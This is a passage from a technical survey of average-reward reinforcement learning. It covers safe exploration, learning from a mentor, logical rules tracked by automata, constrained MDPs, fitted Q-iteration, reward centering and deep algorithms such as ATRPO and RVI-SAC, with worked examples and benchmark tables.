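| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| no requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover with a requirement of 0.98 did just as badly when it planned with the average probabilities but left out the penalty for uncertainty.

The journey can be dangerous even when the agent is able to return, so *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also requires the agent to avoid states it can't yet classify as safe. On a smaller area at the same Martian coordinates, this method explored over 80% of the terrain the rover could safely reach. In a version that ignored the need to return, the rover quickly got stuck.

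Moldovan and Abbeel's approach depends on learning about places before visiting them. Their rover had a height map from orbit and could measure the terrain ahead. An agent in the hallway has no such information, and since both doors lock, it can't open either one, even the good one, under any positive $\delta$. It stays in the hallway and earns 0 forever, while an agent that picks a door at random earns 0.5 on average.

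### Asking for help

An agent can solve the problem by asking one question to someone who knows which door is good. Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor what the mentor would do in the current state. They measure regret against the reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting state, so an agent that goes through the wrong door can't count as successful.

The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions from occasional random questions. Before following a prediction, the agent checks whether the mentor has chosen the same action in a similar state, and asks the mentor if not. The method assumes local generalisation, meaning that if the agent copies what the mentor did in a nearby state, the probabilities of the next state differ from those under the mentor's choice in the current state by at most a constant times the distance between the two states.

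For a rough example, suppose one number describes the state, the agent acts for 100 million steps and all constants are 1. The algorithm makes about a million random queries and treats states as similar if they are within 0.0001 of each other. It then makes about 100 wrong predictions, each with at most a 0.0001 chance of taking the agent somewhere the mentor wouldn't have gone, so the total chance of this is at most 1%. Even if such an error lost the agent all the remaining reward, the expected loss would be about a million units, or 1% of the maximum. Checking for unfamiliar states adds only about 10,000 queries.

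In general, if $n$ numbers describe the state, both the regret and the number of questions are of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and constants. Both therefore become negligible per step as $T$ grows, even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes. This also requires limits on how complex the mentor's policy can be. With ten numbers instead of one, the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks only as $T^{-1/22}$, and it takes about $10^{44}$ steps to fall to 1%.

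The agent can't be expected to do better than the mentor, because it learns only from the mentor's answers and never uses the rewards. According to Plaut and colleagues, Vanessa Kosoy showed in 2019 that an agent can eventually outperform an imperfect mentor if there are finitely many states and possible environments. The mentor must also take only safe actions and have some chance of choosing the best one. Plaut and colleagues' method doesn't require finitely many states, but they don't consider it ready for practical use. One obstacle is that the agent must measure perfectly how similar states are, which amounts to always recognising when it is in an unfamiliar situation.

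## What happens when the task adds rules or constraints?

So far, the reward for each step has depended only on the current state and action. Some requirements instead depend on the whole history, such as requiring a robot to keep returning to its charging station or a controller to eventually settle on one operating mode. Others limit an average, such as the average delay in a network. Both kinds can cause problems even in an environment where the agent can undo every mistake.

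### Tracking a rule with an automaton

Suppose the agent in the two-room environment must eventually stay in one of the rooms forever, and either room will do. If we label room 1 "a" and room 2 "not a", the rule is "eventually always a, or eventually always not a". The agent's current room doesn't show whether it is following this rule, so the agent needs some memory.

A Büchi automaton can express a rule about the agent's history. It has finitely many states of its own, and at every step it reads the label of the agent's current state and uses it to update its own state. Some of its transitions count as accepting, and a history satisfies the rule if it can produce infinitely many accepting transitions. Omega-regular rules are those that Büchi automata can express.

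An automaton for the settling rule needs three main states. It starts in "waiting" and can switch to "committed to room 1" while the agent is in room 1, or to "committed to room 2" while the agent is in room 2. After the switch, every step that starts in the chosen room is accepting. Once a step starts outside that room, no accepting transition can follow.

The agent decides when to commit, as part of its action. Kazemi and colleagues use automata that are "good for MDPs", which means the agent can make these decisions without knowing the future and still satisfy the rule with the highest possible probability. Every omega-regular rule has such an automaton.

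The environment and the automaton form a product MDP, whose states are pairs such as "room 1, waiting". If each accepting transition gives a reward of 1, the rule becomes an ordinary reward. A stationary policy in the product can use the automaton's state as its memory.

The two rooms are communicating, but the product isn't, because an agent that has committed to room 1 can't go back to waiting or commit to room 2. The product isn't even weakly communicating, because the agent can stay committed forever. An agent that keeps exploring will eventually break its commitment. It can still walk between the rooms, but it earns 0 from then on. Yu and Heidt's method for multichain environments could in principle learn in this product, but once the agent has broken a commitment, a single stream of experience can't supply the data the method needs.

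### Resetting the automaton

Kazemi and colleagues add a reset action that returns the automaton to its starting state without changing the environment. The reward is a negative number $c$ for a reset, 1 for an accepting transition and 0 for everything else.

With this reset action, the product of a communicating environment and the automaton is communicating. To see why, let $(s,q)$ and $(s',q')$ be any two pairs that the agent can reach from the start, $(s_0,q_0)$. The agent can travel from $s$ to $s_0$ because the environment is communicating. The automaton may be in any state when the agent arrives, but a reset then brings the pair to $(s_0,q_0)$. From there, the agent can reach $(s',q')$.

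A reset erases the automaton's memory but not the agent's history, so it makes sense only for rules that a bad start cannot permanently violate. Kazemi and colleagues therefore require an absolute liveness rule, which means that at least one history satisfies the rule, and that any such history still satisfies it after any finite sequence of events is added at the front. Examples are "visit a at some point", "visit a again and again" and "eventually visit a at every step". In a communicating environment, the best achievable probability of satisfying such a rule is either 0 or 1.

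"Never enter the crater" doesn't qualify, because one early visit permanently violates it. A designer could replace it with "eventually stop entering the crater", which does qualify but allows any finite number of visits. The method therefore doesn't protect against irreversible mistakes.

If the environment is only weakly communicating, a history that satisfies the rule must also still satisfy it after the *removal* of any finite beginning. Suppose the two rooms have a lobby that the agent leaves for good, and the rule is "visit the lobby at some point". An agent that starts in the lobby has satisfied the rule, and the automaton records this. If the agent then resets the automaton from one of the rooms, it can never restore the record, so the product isn't weakly communicating. The rule "visit a again and again" avoids this problem because whether a history satisfies it doesn't depend on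 how the history began.

### How large must the penalty be?

If the penalty for resetting is too small, an agent can keep collecting rewards by repeatedly making and breaking a commitment. Suppose the rule is "eventually always a, or b again and again". The agent can stay in states labelled "a" for nine steps at a time before it has to leave, and it can visit a state labelled "b" once every 100 steps. Visiting b satisfies the rule but earns only 0.01 per step. The agent could instead commit to a, collect nine rewards, leave, reset and return, which takes 11 steps. With $c = -1$ for each reset, this earns $8/11$, or about 0.73 per step, but never satisfies the rule.

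Kazemi and colleagues prove that a large enough penalty prevents this. Let $p$ be the long-run share of steps on which a policy resets. At best, every other step is accepting, so the policy earns at most

$$p\,c + (1-p).$$

A policy that eventually stops resetting earns at least 0. Let $p_{\min}$ be the smallest positive value of $p$ for any deterministic stationary policy in the product. If $c$ is below

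$$c^* = -\frac{1}{p_{\min}},$$

then $pc$ is below −1, so every policy that keeps resetting earns less than 0 and can't be optimal. An optimal policy therefore stops resetting. If the agent can satisfy the rule at all, this policy has a positive reward rate, which means that it keeps producing accepting transitions and satisfies the rule.

If $p_{\min}$ is 0.01, the threshold is −100. With $c = -101$, a policy that resets on 1% of its steps earns at most $-1.01 + 0.99 = -0.02$. With $c = -50$, the upper bound for the same policy would be 0.49, which could be more than an honest policy earns.

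The learner doesn't know $p_{\min}$, because it depends on the unknown transition probabilities. In the 11-room corridor where failed attempts lead back to room 1, a policy that resets only in room 11 might do so about once every 2,000 steps, so the threshold could be around −2,000. Choosing a very large penalty to be safe makes learning harder. In one experiment, the penalty was 150, the step size $\alpha$ was 0.2 and $\eta$ was 0.1. Starting from zero, a single reset changes the estimated reward rate by $0.1 \times 0.2 \times (-150) = -3$, although the best rate lies between 0 and 1.

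The proof also covers only stationary policies in the product. For the rule "eventually always a", a non-stationary agent could stay in room 1 for one step, leave and reset, then stay for two steps, then three, and so on. Its resets become so rare that their penalty vanishes in the long run, so its reward averages 1 per step even though it never satisfies the rule. This gap doesn't affect Q-learning's final greedy policy, which is stationary.

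### Does the convergence theorem apply?

Kazemi and colleagues conclude that Differential Q-learning converges to a policy that satisfies the rule, citing the 2021 theorem by Wan and colleagues. That theorem requires the optimality equation to have a unique solution up to a constant. Kazemi and colleagues list this condition but don't check whether the product meets it.

In the product for the settling rule, the optimality equation has solutions that differ by more than an additive constant. Staying committed to room 1 and staying committed to room 2 both earn 1 per step, so each is a recurrent class under some optimal policy. Switching between them requires a reset, which loses more than 100 units of reward when $c = -100$. The values of the two committed states can therefore differ by any amount from 0 to 100. A larger penalty widens this range.

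The 2024 theorem by Wan and colleagues closes this gap because it doesn't require a unique solution. If its conditions on step sizes and visits hold and the penalty is large enough, the greedy policy eventually satisfies the rule whenever some policy can.

While learning, however, the agent has to keep exploring, so an agent that is supposed to settle in one room keeps leaving it. To satisfy the rule itself, it has to stop exploring at some point.

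### Learning without restarting the environment

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two that use discounted Q-learning. Hahn and co-authors' 2019 method turns the rule into the task of reaching a target state, and Bozkurt and co-authors' 2020 method uses a discount factor that depends on the state. In the first experiment, Kazemi and colleagues never restarted the environment or the automaton from outside. For each method and test problem, they sampled 200 combinations of settings and trained for 10 million steps with each.

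On many problems, neither discounted method produced a policy with any chance of satisfying the rule under any of the 200 combinations. On every problem, the average-reward method produced policies that satisfied the rule with probability 1 under some combinations, though others failed.

The experiment by Kazemi and colleagues shows that an agent needs a way to recover after a broken commitment. They also take their results as support for average reward over discounting in continuing tasks. But only their own method had the reset action, and the discounted methods could get stuck without it, so the experiment doesn't show that the average-reward criterion caused the difference. Giving the discounted methods the same reset action would have tested that.

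In the second experiment, the discounted methods could restart periodically from a good initial state, while the average-reward method still had to recover from its own mistakes. Kazemi and colleagues tuned all three by hand and used a model checker to confirm that the learned policies were optimal. These are the training times in seconds for five of the ten problems, averaged over five runs:

| Problem | Product states | Average reward, no restarts | Hahn and co-authors | Bozkurt and co-authors |
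|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The average-reward method was fastest on three of the ten problems and tied for fastest on one. At least one discounted method was faster on the other six, including the two largest. If restarts are available, doing without them has no clear speed advantage.

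Eight of the ten problems used a penalty of 1. The proof requires a larger penalty, because $p_{\min}$ is below 1, which puts the threshold below −1. The learned policies were still optimal, so meeting the threshold is sufficient but often far from necessary.

### A rule and a reward together

A designer may want the agent to prioritize satisfying a rule, and then to earn as much reward as possible. Researchers call this a lexicographic objective because reward matters only when comparing policies that do equally well on the rule.

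Suppose staying in room 2 gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. The rule is to visit room 1 again and again. An agent that stays in room 2 for $k$ steps, then goes to room 1 and back, earns

$$\frac{k}{k+2}$$

per step. This is 0.83 for $k = 10$ and 0.99 for $k = 198$. It gets as close to 1 as we like, but no fixed $k$ reaches 1, and an agent that never leaves room 2 breaks the rule.

An agent that stays for one step before the first trip, two before the second, three before the third and so on satisfies the rule and has a reward rate of exactly 1. But it needs unlimited memory, because it has to count ever higher. Any policy with finite memory that satisfies the rule visits room 1 on some positive share $f$ of its steps, so its reward rate is at most $1-f$.

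The perfect policy may not be what the designer wants. After a million steps, the agent waits about 1,400 steps between visits to room 1, and the waits keep growing. If room 1 is a charging station, requiring visits "again and again" is too weak, and the designer should set a maximum number of steps between visits.

To find a nearly optimal policy with finite memory, Kazemi and colleagues add a switch to the product. While the switch is off, the agent earns the ordinary reward, and at each step the switch turns on with probability $\beta$. While it is on, the agent earns less at every step than it could earn with the switch off. Taking an accepting transition turns the switch off, and the agent can also turn it off directly for a large penalty. In the two-room example with $\beta = 0.001$, the agent goes to room 1 after 1,000 steps on average, so it earns $1000/1002$, or about 0.998 per step.

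For any $\varepsilon$, if $\beta is small enough and the penalty is then set large enough, every optimal stationary policy in this product does as well as possible on the rule and comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward rate. In seven tests, the learned policies satisfied the rule with probability 1. Their average reward was 0.999 in one test, where the optimum was 1, and within 0.1 of the optimum in the other six.

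Kazemi and colleagues also state that the agent can reach the exact optimum by letting $\beta$ fall to zero at any speed, but this is wrong if $\beta$ falls too fast. If $\beta$ is $1/(n+1)^2$ on step $n$, the switch turns on less than once on average over the whole run, so the agent eventually stays in room 2 forever and breaks the rule. If $\beta$ is $1/(n+1)$, the probabilities add up to infinity, and the agent keeps visiting room 1.

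### Limits on average cost

A constrained MDP gives the agent a second quantity to keep at an acceptable average level. A wireless transmitter, for example, may have to minimise its average power use while keeping its average delay below a limit. If $\bar g_\pi$ is the long-run average of the second quantity and $b$ is the required level, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } \bar r_\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \bar g_\pi \ge b.$$

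Discounting can hide a violation of such a limit. If an agent incurs no cost for 50 steps and a cost of 1 on every step after that, its long-run average cost is 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, its discounted average cost is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005.

In a weakly communicating environment, a constrained problem may have no optimal stationary policy. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) gives an example that we can again picture as two rooms. Staying in room 2 gives a reward of 1, staying in room 1 gives 1 unit of the second quantity, and moving between rooms gives neither. The agent must average at least 1/2 unit of the second quantity per step.

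Ideally, the agent would spend half its time staying in each room and earn a reward of 1/2 per step. But a stationary policy has to change rooms with some fixed probability, and every move wastes a step. Suppose it leaves room 1 with probability $\varepsilon$ and room 2 with probability $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. It then meets the constraint exactly and earns

$$\frac12 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

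This is 0.39 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.499 for $\varepsilon = 0.001$, but it never reaches 1/2, because at $\varepsilon = 0$ the agent stays in its starting room forever. In a unichain environment, the achievable shares of time form a closed set, so some policy attains any limit they approach.

A policy that tracks time can reach 1/2 by staying $n$ steps in each room on its $n$th round. The stays have to grow slowly, because if they doubled in length each round, the running averages would keep oscillating, as in the one-state example at the beginning.

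In *Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in Reinforcement Learning on Online Markov Decision Processes*, Cheung (2019) studied how often an agent should switch when it has to balance several outcomes. Making $m$ switches in $T$ steps wastes about $m/T$ of the time. But with fewer switches, each block is longer, at about $T/m$ steps, and stopping in the middle of one leaves an imbalance of about $1/m$. The two losses are equal when $m$ is about $\sqrt{T}$, or roughly 1,000 switches in a million steps. Cheung's algorithm combines UCRL2 with a rule that delays changes of direction to control how often the agent switches.

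### Putting a price on the constraint

A common way to handle a constraint $\bar g_\pi \ge b$ is to choose a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and maximise $\bar r_\pi + \lambda(\bar g_\pi - b)$ without the constraint. For every $\lambda \ge 0$, the maximum is at least as high as the best constrained value, because the added term is nonnegative for any policy that meets the constraint. Strong duality means that the two are equal for some $\lambda$.

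In the two-room example, the agent can earn either 1 per step in room 2 or $\lambda$ per step in room 1, so the best value is

$$\max(1,\lambda) - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

This is lowest at $\lambda = 1$, where it equals 1/2, the reward rate that stationary policies can approach but not reach. But staying in room 2 forever is also optimal at $\lambda = 1$, although it violates the constraint completely. Choosing the right $\lambda$ therefore gives the correct value but doesn't by itself give a policy that satisfies the constraint.

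Yu, Baek and Lee proved strong duality for every weakly communicating constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions in which some stationary policy meets the constraint. The usual proof for unichain environments uses linear programming, in which the possible long-run shares of time spent on each state-action pair form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. In a weakly communicating environment, stationary policies achieve all the corners and the whole interior of this polytope but miss some boundary points, such as the point in the example that represents staying in each room half the time. These missing points can prevent a stationary policy from reaching the optimum, but they don't change the optimal value. Whether strong duality also holds for stationary policies in multichain environments is unclear.

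### Learning under a constraint

A learner in a constrained MDP tries to keep both its total regret and its total violation low. Regret is measured against the best reward rate that the constraint allows. Violation is the sum of $b - g$ over all steps, where $g$ is the amount of the second quantity the learner obtains at each step.

Yu, Baek and Lee use strong duality to analyse an algorithm that raises the penalty for violating the constraint when the agent has violated it and lowers the penalty when the agent has satisfied it with slack. For environments whose transition probabilities are linear in known features, they prove that total regret and total constraint violation over $T$ steps are both at most of order $T^{2/3}$. The best earlier bound for an efficient algorithm was $T^{3/4}$.

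Each change in price also changes the reward the agent plans for, and with it all the values. If the algorithm updates the price once every $H$ steps, this contributes an error of order $\sqrt{HT}$, and with their choice of $H = T^{1/3}$ that is $T^{2/3}$. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid the problem by adding the total violation so far, $z$, to the state. If the next step changes the total to $z'$, the agent plans with the reward

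$$r + \Phi(z) - \Phi(z').$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero when the total violation $z$ is negative, rises quadratically until $z$ reaches $\sqrt{T}$, and then rises linearly. An agent well within its limit therefore receives no penalty for a small violation. Once it has used up its allowance, the penalty for each additional unit of violation grows with $z$, up to a maximum. For example, if the agent acts for a million steps and some policy can beat the required average by 0.1, one more unit of violation adds a penalty of about 2 when $z$ is 100, and 20 when $z$ is 1,000 or more. The rule for calculating the reward never changes, and the penalties over the agent's whole life add up to $\Phi$ of the final total.

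With this method, both totals are of order $\sqrt{T}$ in environments small enough for a table, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. It is the first algorithm to achieve this in weakly communicating environments with a polynomial number of operations. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, that number is of order $S^2AT^{5/2}$, or about $8 \times 10^{15}$ for two states, two actions and a million steps. In a test with 32,000 steps, the new algorithm had lower regret and lower violation than the price-based one. Another earlier method had negative regret because it earned more than the constraint allows, but its violation grew linearly.

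Both 2026 guarantees assume that an optimal stationary policy exists, so they don't cover the two-room example. The algorithms also require as inputs the spans of that policy's differential values and the margin by which some policy can beat the required average. Because a surplus at one time cancels a shortfall at another, the agent can break the limit for long periods even when total violation is low. An operator who can't accept such periods needs a limit on each step or short stretch of time instead of on the average.

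## Do the methods work with neural networks?

Most of the guarantees so far assume a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair. A walking robot's state consists of dozens of joint angles and speeds, so no table could hold all its states. Researchers therefore use a neural network to compute values from the state. Experience in one state also changes the estimates for similar states, so the agent doesn't have to visit every state.

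But because of this sharing, the convergence proofs no longer apply, and the estimates can diverge even in a loop of two states. Suppose state A always leads to B, B always leads to A, every reward is 0, and the agent already knows that the reward rate is 0. It stores one number $w$ instead of a table, and estimates the value of A as $w$ and the value of B as $2w$. The correct answer is $w = 0$. With step size $\alpha$, an update in A changes $w$ by $\alpha w$, and an update in B changes it by $-2\alpha w$. If the agent updates both states equally often, $w$ shrinks to zero. But if it learns from stored data in which 80% of the steps start in A, $w$ grows by $0.4\alpha w$ per update on average. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it doubles about every 18 updates. A table would converge with either mixture, because every update brings its two entries closer together.

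### Learning from a fixed dataset

Fitted Q-iteration applies value iteration to a fixed set of recorded steps. In each round, the learner uses its current function $f$ to compute the target $r + \max_{a'} f(s',a')$ for every recorded step, then fits a new function to these targets by least squares. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* gives the first bounds on how much data such a method needs in weakly communicating environments with general function approximation. The paper's version multiplies the function fitted in round $k$ by $k/(k+2)$. This pulls the values towards zero, as in anchored value iteration, and resembles weight decay, a common way to keep a network's parameters small.

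If $e$ is the largest fitting error in any round, the policy's loss after $K$ rounds is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{K} + K e.$$

A loss of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires about $1/\varepsilon$ rounds and a fitting error of about $\varepsilon^2$. With $n$ independent samples, the fitting error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, so $n$ must be about $1/\varepsilon^4$. This holds if the learner recentres the values after each round by subtracting the midpoint between the largest and the smallest. Without recentring, the values can grow in proportion to $K$, and $n$ must be about $1/\varepsilon^6$. If the data come from a single trajectory, $n$ must be about $1/\varepsilon^8$ with recentring and $1/\varepsilon^{12}$ without, so halving the loss requires 256 or 4,096 times as much data.

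A neural network may not meet the conditions for these bounds. Applying the operator $T$ to any function the network can represent must give another function it can represent. Otherwise, the bound contains an extra error that more data can't remove. The learner must also find the best possible fit in every round, which training a network doesn't guarantee. Recentring requires the largest and smallest values over all state-action pairs, which are hard to find in a large state space.

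The data must also cover the whole environment. Let $C$ be the largest value, over all policies and state-action pairs, of the probability of moving to a pair in one step divided by that pair's share of the data. The bound that holds for every starting state contains $C^3$. In a deterministic environment where the agent can move to $N$ pairs, at least one of them makes up at most $1/N$ of the data, so $C$ is at least $N$. With a million pairs, $C^3$ is at least $10^{18}$, whereas the data needed for a table grows only in proportion to $N$. Earlier results needed data only on the pairs that an optimal policy visits, but they made stronger assumptions about the environment, such as ergodicity.

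### Following the gradient of the reward rate

Instead of deriving a policy from values, an agent can adjust the policy directly. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of a network that computes the action probabilities $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The average-reward policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \bar r_\pi = \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, q_\pi(s,a),$$

where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$ and $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the differential value of taking action $a$ there and then following the current policy. In words, the agent should make actions with high differential values more likely, especially in states it visits often.

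Suppose the machine's owner always calls the ordinary crew. The machine is broken 1/6 of the time, and, as in the policy iteration example, the express crew's extra chance of success is worth 0.067 more than its price. The gradient with respect to the probability of calling the express crew is therefore $0.067/6 = 0.011$.

The formula doesn't require the agent to work out how the policy change affects $d_\pi$. To see why, take the exact difference between two policies' reward rates, which Zhang and Ross (2021), in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, prove for unichain environments:

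$$\bar r_{\pi'} - \bar r_\pi = \sum_s d_{\pi'}(s) \sum_a \pi'(a \mid s)\,\big[q_\pi(s,a) - v_\pi(s)\big].$$

If the owner switches completely to the express crew, the machine is broken only 1/10 of the time, and the average reward rises by $0.067/10 = 0.0067$, from 0.833 to 0.84. For a very small change in policy, $d_{\pi'}$ is almost the same as $d_\pi$, which gives the gradient formula.

An actor-critic method uses this formula with two networks. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates differential values. If the TD error $R - \hat r + V(S') - V(S)$ is positive, the result was better than the critic's estimate, so the actor makes that action more likely.

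Theory for these methods usually assumes an ergodic environment. A communicating environment has a single best reward rate, but the gradient formula requires a single rate and a single set of time shares for every policy the actor uses. The critic also needs data from every state. In stay-or-move, an actor that settles on always staying has no unique time shares, and its critic receives no data from the other room. The multichain policy gradient method described earlier avoids both problems by keeping every action's probability above a minimum.

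Even in an ergodic environment, a small policy change can shift the time shares a lot. Zhang and Ross bound this shift using Kemeny's constant, the average number of steps to reach a state drawn at random according to $d_\pi$. This average is the same from every starting state. The time shares change by at most $\kappa - 1$ times as much as the policy, where $\kappa$ is the largest value of Kemeny's constant for any policy. For the machine, $\kappa - 1$ is 1.67. For an agent that leaves each of two rooms with probability 0.001, it is 500, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

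*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph, describes the statistical theory of actor-critic methods as considerably less developed than that of value-based ones.

### Subtracting the average from discounted rewards

Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms use discounting, even in continuing tasks. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, improve them by subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward. The method relies on a decomposition of discounted values that follows from Blackwell's work:

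$$V^\gamma_\pi(s) = \frac{\bar r_\pi}{1-\gamma} + v_\pi(s) + e^\gamma_\pi(s).$$

The first term is the same for every state. The second is the differential value, and the third shrinks to zero as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

In one of their examples, an agent goes around a loop of three states, A, B and C. It receives a reward of 3 when it leaves A and nothing otherwise, so the reward rate is 1. The differential values are 1, −1 and 0, while the discounted values are much larger:

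| Discount factor | Constant term | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 11.1 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 101.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,001.0 | 999.0 | 1,000.0 |

The states' values differ by about 2 at every discount factor. At 0.999 the values are near 1,000, so an error of 1% is enough to hide the difference, as in the two-choice example. A network also has to learn the constant 1,000 that all the states share, usually starting from near zero. With centering, one number $\hat r$ accounts for this constant, and the network learns values between about −1 and 1.

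Centering also cancels constant shifts in the rewards. Adding 100 to every reward in a continuing task doesn't change which policy is best, but it adds 10,000 to every discounted value at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100,000 at $\gamma = 0.999$. With centering, $\hat r$ also rises by 100, so the centered rewards stay the same.

The simplest estimate of the reward rate is a running average of past rewards. When the agent learns off-policy, this average estimates the behaviour policy's rate rather than the target policy's, and an error of $k$ in the rate adds an error of $k/(1-\gamma)$ to every value. In a test with seven states, the target policy earned 0.25 per step and one behaviour policy earned about 0.5. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that difference corresponds to an error of about 25, as large as the constant that centering was meant to remove.

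Naik and colleagues therefore also use the TD error to update $\hat r$, as in Differential TD-learning, but keep the discount factor:

$$\delta = R - \hat r + \gamma V(S') - V(S), \qquad \hat r \leftarrow \hat r + \eta\alpha\delta.$$

When values are stored in a table, centering removes most of the constant. In the three-state loop with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\eta = 1$, the constant falls from 100 to about 0.33. In the queueing problem with ten servers, centered Q-learning performed no worse as the discount factor approached 1.

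### Does centering help on larger problems?

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) tested centering on 15 robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator and six Atari games. They added it to four actor-critic algorithms (DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO) and to DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning. They measured how much each algorithm's reward rate exceeded that of a policy that acts at random.

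The task in which a humanoid robot runs and restarts after falling shows clearly how centering can help. The table gives the change in each algorithm's margin after a change to the discount factor or the rewards:

| Change | DDPG | TD3 | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999, uncentered | −75% | −53% | −68% | −42% |
| $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999, centered | −3% | −13% | −9% | −7% |
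| 100 added to every reward, uncentered | −106% | −132% | −114% | −46% |
| 100 added to every reward, centered | −3% | −8% | −3% | −2% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the algorithm did worse than acting at random.

The discount factor still mattered with centering. On two tasks without resets, raising it to 0.999 reduced centered SAC's margin by 51% and 41%. None of the algorithms had solved these tasks at 0.99 either.

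With each algorithm at its best settings and the original rewards, centering increased the average margin across the 15 robot tasks by 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. The SAC figure is misleading because it comes mostly from a 2,273% gain on one task, Swimmer. Without Swimmer, SAC's average gain is 7%. The comparison also somewhat favours centering because, in most tasks, Wan and colleagues chose the best of 15 combinations of settings for the centered algorithms but the best of only two for the originals. Chance could therefore account for some of the smaller gains. There is much stronger evidence that centering protects against large discount factors and shifted rewards.

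Estimating the reward rate from TD errors worked best overall. A running average of rewards also helped the off-policy algorithms, even though it estimates the wrong policy's rate. Using the average value of a fixed set of state-action pairs helped in some tasks and hurt in others.

### Algorithms that drop the discount factor

Other researchers have modified deep algorithms to maximise the reward rate itself. Zhang and Ross started with TRPO, an actor-critic method that limits how far the policy can change in each update. TRPO's theory guarantees a minimum improvement per update, but they showed that this guarantee becomes meaningless as the discount factor approaches 1. They derived a new guarantee that uses Kemeny's constant instead of the discount factor. The resulting algorithm, ATRPO, subtracts the average reward of the latest batch of experience from each reward and trains its critic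 on differential values.

Experiments compared ATRPO with TRPO on three simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, the simplest, TRPO with its best discount factor did as well as ATRPO. On Humanoid, ATRPO collected 50% more total reward in tests of up to 1,000 steps and 913% more in tests of up to 10,000. The gap was so large in the longer tests because a test ended when the robot fell. In ten long runs, ATRPO's robot never fell, while half of TRPO's runs ended within about 450 steps. In TRPO's best run, the robot was faster than ATRPO's at first but fell after about 5,000 steps.

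Ma, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Trust Region Methods*, adapted the widely used PPO algorithm in a similar way. Their algorithm, APO, did better than the discounted version in most MuJoCo tasks. Since the Bellman equation determines differential values only up to a constant, a critic's estimates can all drift up or down together. APO adds a penalty to prevent this "value drift". *ACPO* (2023) extends this kind of method to problems with constraints on average cost, and limits how much an update can violate them.

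ATRPO and APO are on-policy, so they must collect new data for each update. *RVI-SAC* (Hisaki and Ono, 2024) adapts soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old data and rewards the agent for keeping its actions random. Its critic uses RVI Q-learning. A network has no table of values to sum, so the reference function is the average value of the best action over a random batch of stored states. This average fluctuates from batch to batch, so the algorithm smooths it over time. On the Ant robot, learning was much worse without the smoothing. Two of the three single reference pairs tested on Ant did worse than the batch average, so the choice of reference pair matters with neural networks too.

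The proof that SAC improves its policy also had to change. With discounting, a policy with higher values in every state is better. Differential values measure rewards relative to the policy's own reward rate, so higher ones don't imply a better policy. Hisaki and Ono proved instead that no exact update reduces the reward rate, where reward includes the bonus for randomness.

RVI-SAC did at least as well as SAC with its best discount factor on five of six MuJoCo robots, all but HalfCheetah. SAC needed a discount factor of 0.999 on Swimmer but did better with 0.99 on the others, so the main benefit of RVI-SAC is that it has no discount factor to tune. RVI-SAC also beat ARO-DDPG, an earlier average-reward algorithm, on every robot. Hisaki and Ono attribute this mainly to the bonus for randomness, which ARO-DDPG lacks.

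*Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic* presents another version of SAC, called ASAC. ASAC estimates the reward rate from batches of stored steps and prevents drift by subtracting the value of one fixed state-action pair. On the same six robots, it learned faster and reached higher rewards than ATRPO, APO and ARO-DDPG, but the paper doesn't compare it with RVI-SAC.

Two policies with the same reward rate can carry very different risks. For example, one might earn 1 at every step, while the other earns 100 on 1% of steps and nothing on the rest. *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) introduced the first algorithms that learn the whole long-run distribution of rewards per step. The paper proves convergence only for the tabular algorithms, but it also gives versions for larger problems.

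### Were the benchmarks really continuing?

The robot tasks in these comparisons weren't truly continuing. In four of the six, the robot can fall or flip over, and the simulator then returns it to a starting position. Average-reward algorithms treat this reset as an ordinary step with a penalty. RVI-SAC's experiments also limited episodes to 1,000 steps, so even Swimmer and HalfCheetah, which never end early, were reset regularly.

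The size of the penalty can matter a lot. Zhang and Ross used 100 and found that the exact value made little difference. But when Hisaki and Ono tried fixed penalties of 0, 10, 100, 250 and 500 on Ant, every value except 10 reduced performance. RVI-SAC therefore sets a maximum frequency of falls and adjusts the penalty to meet it, as in the constrained problems discussed earlier. ASAC's penalty is the average reward of the steps without a fall.

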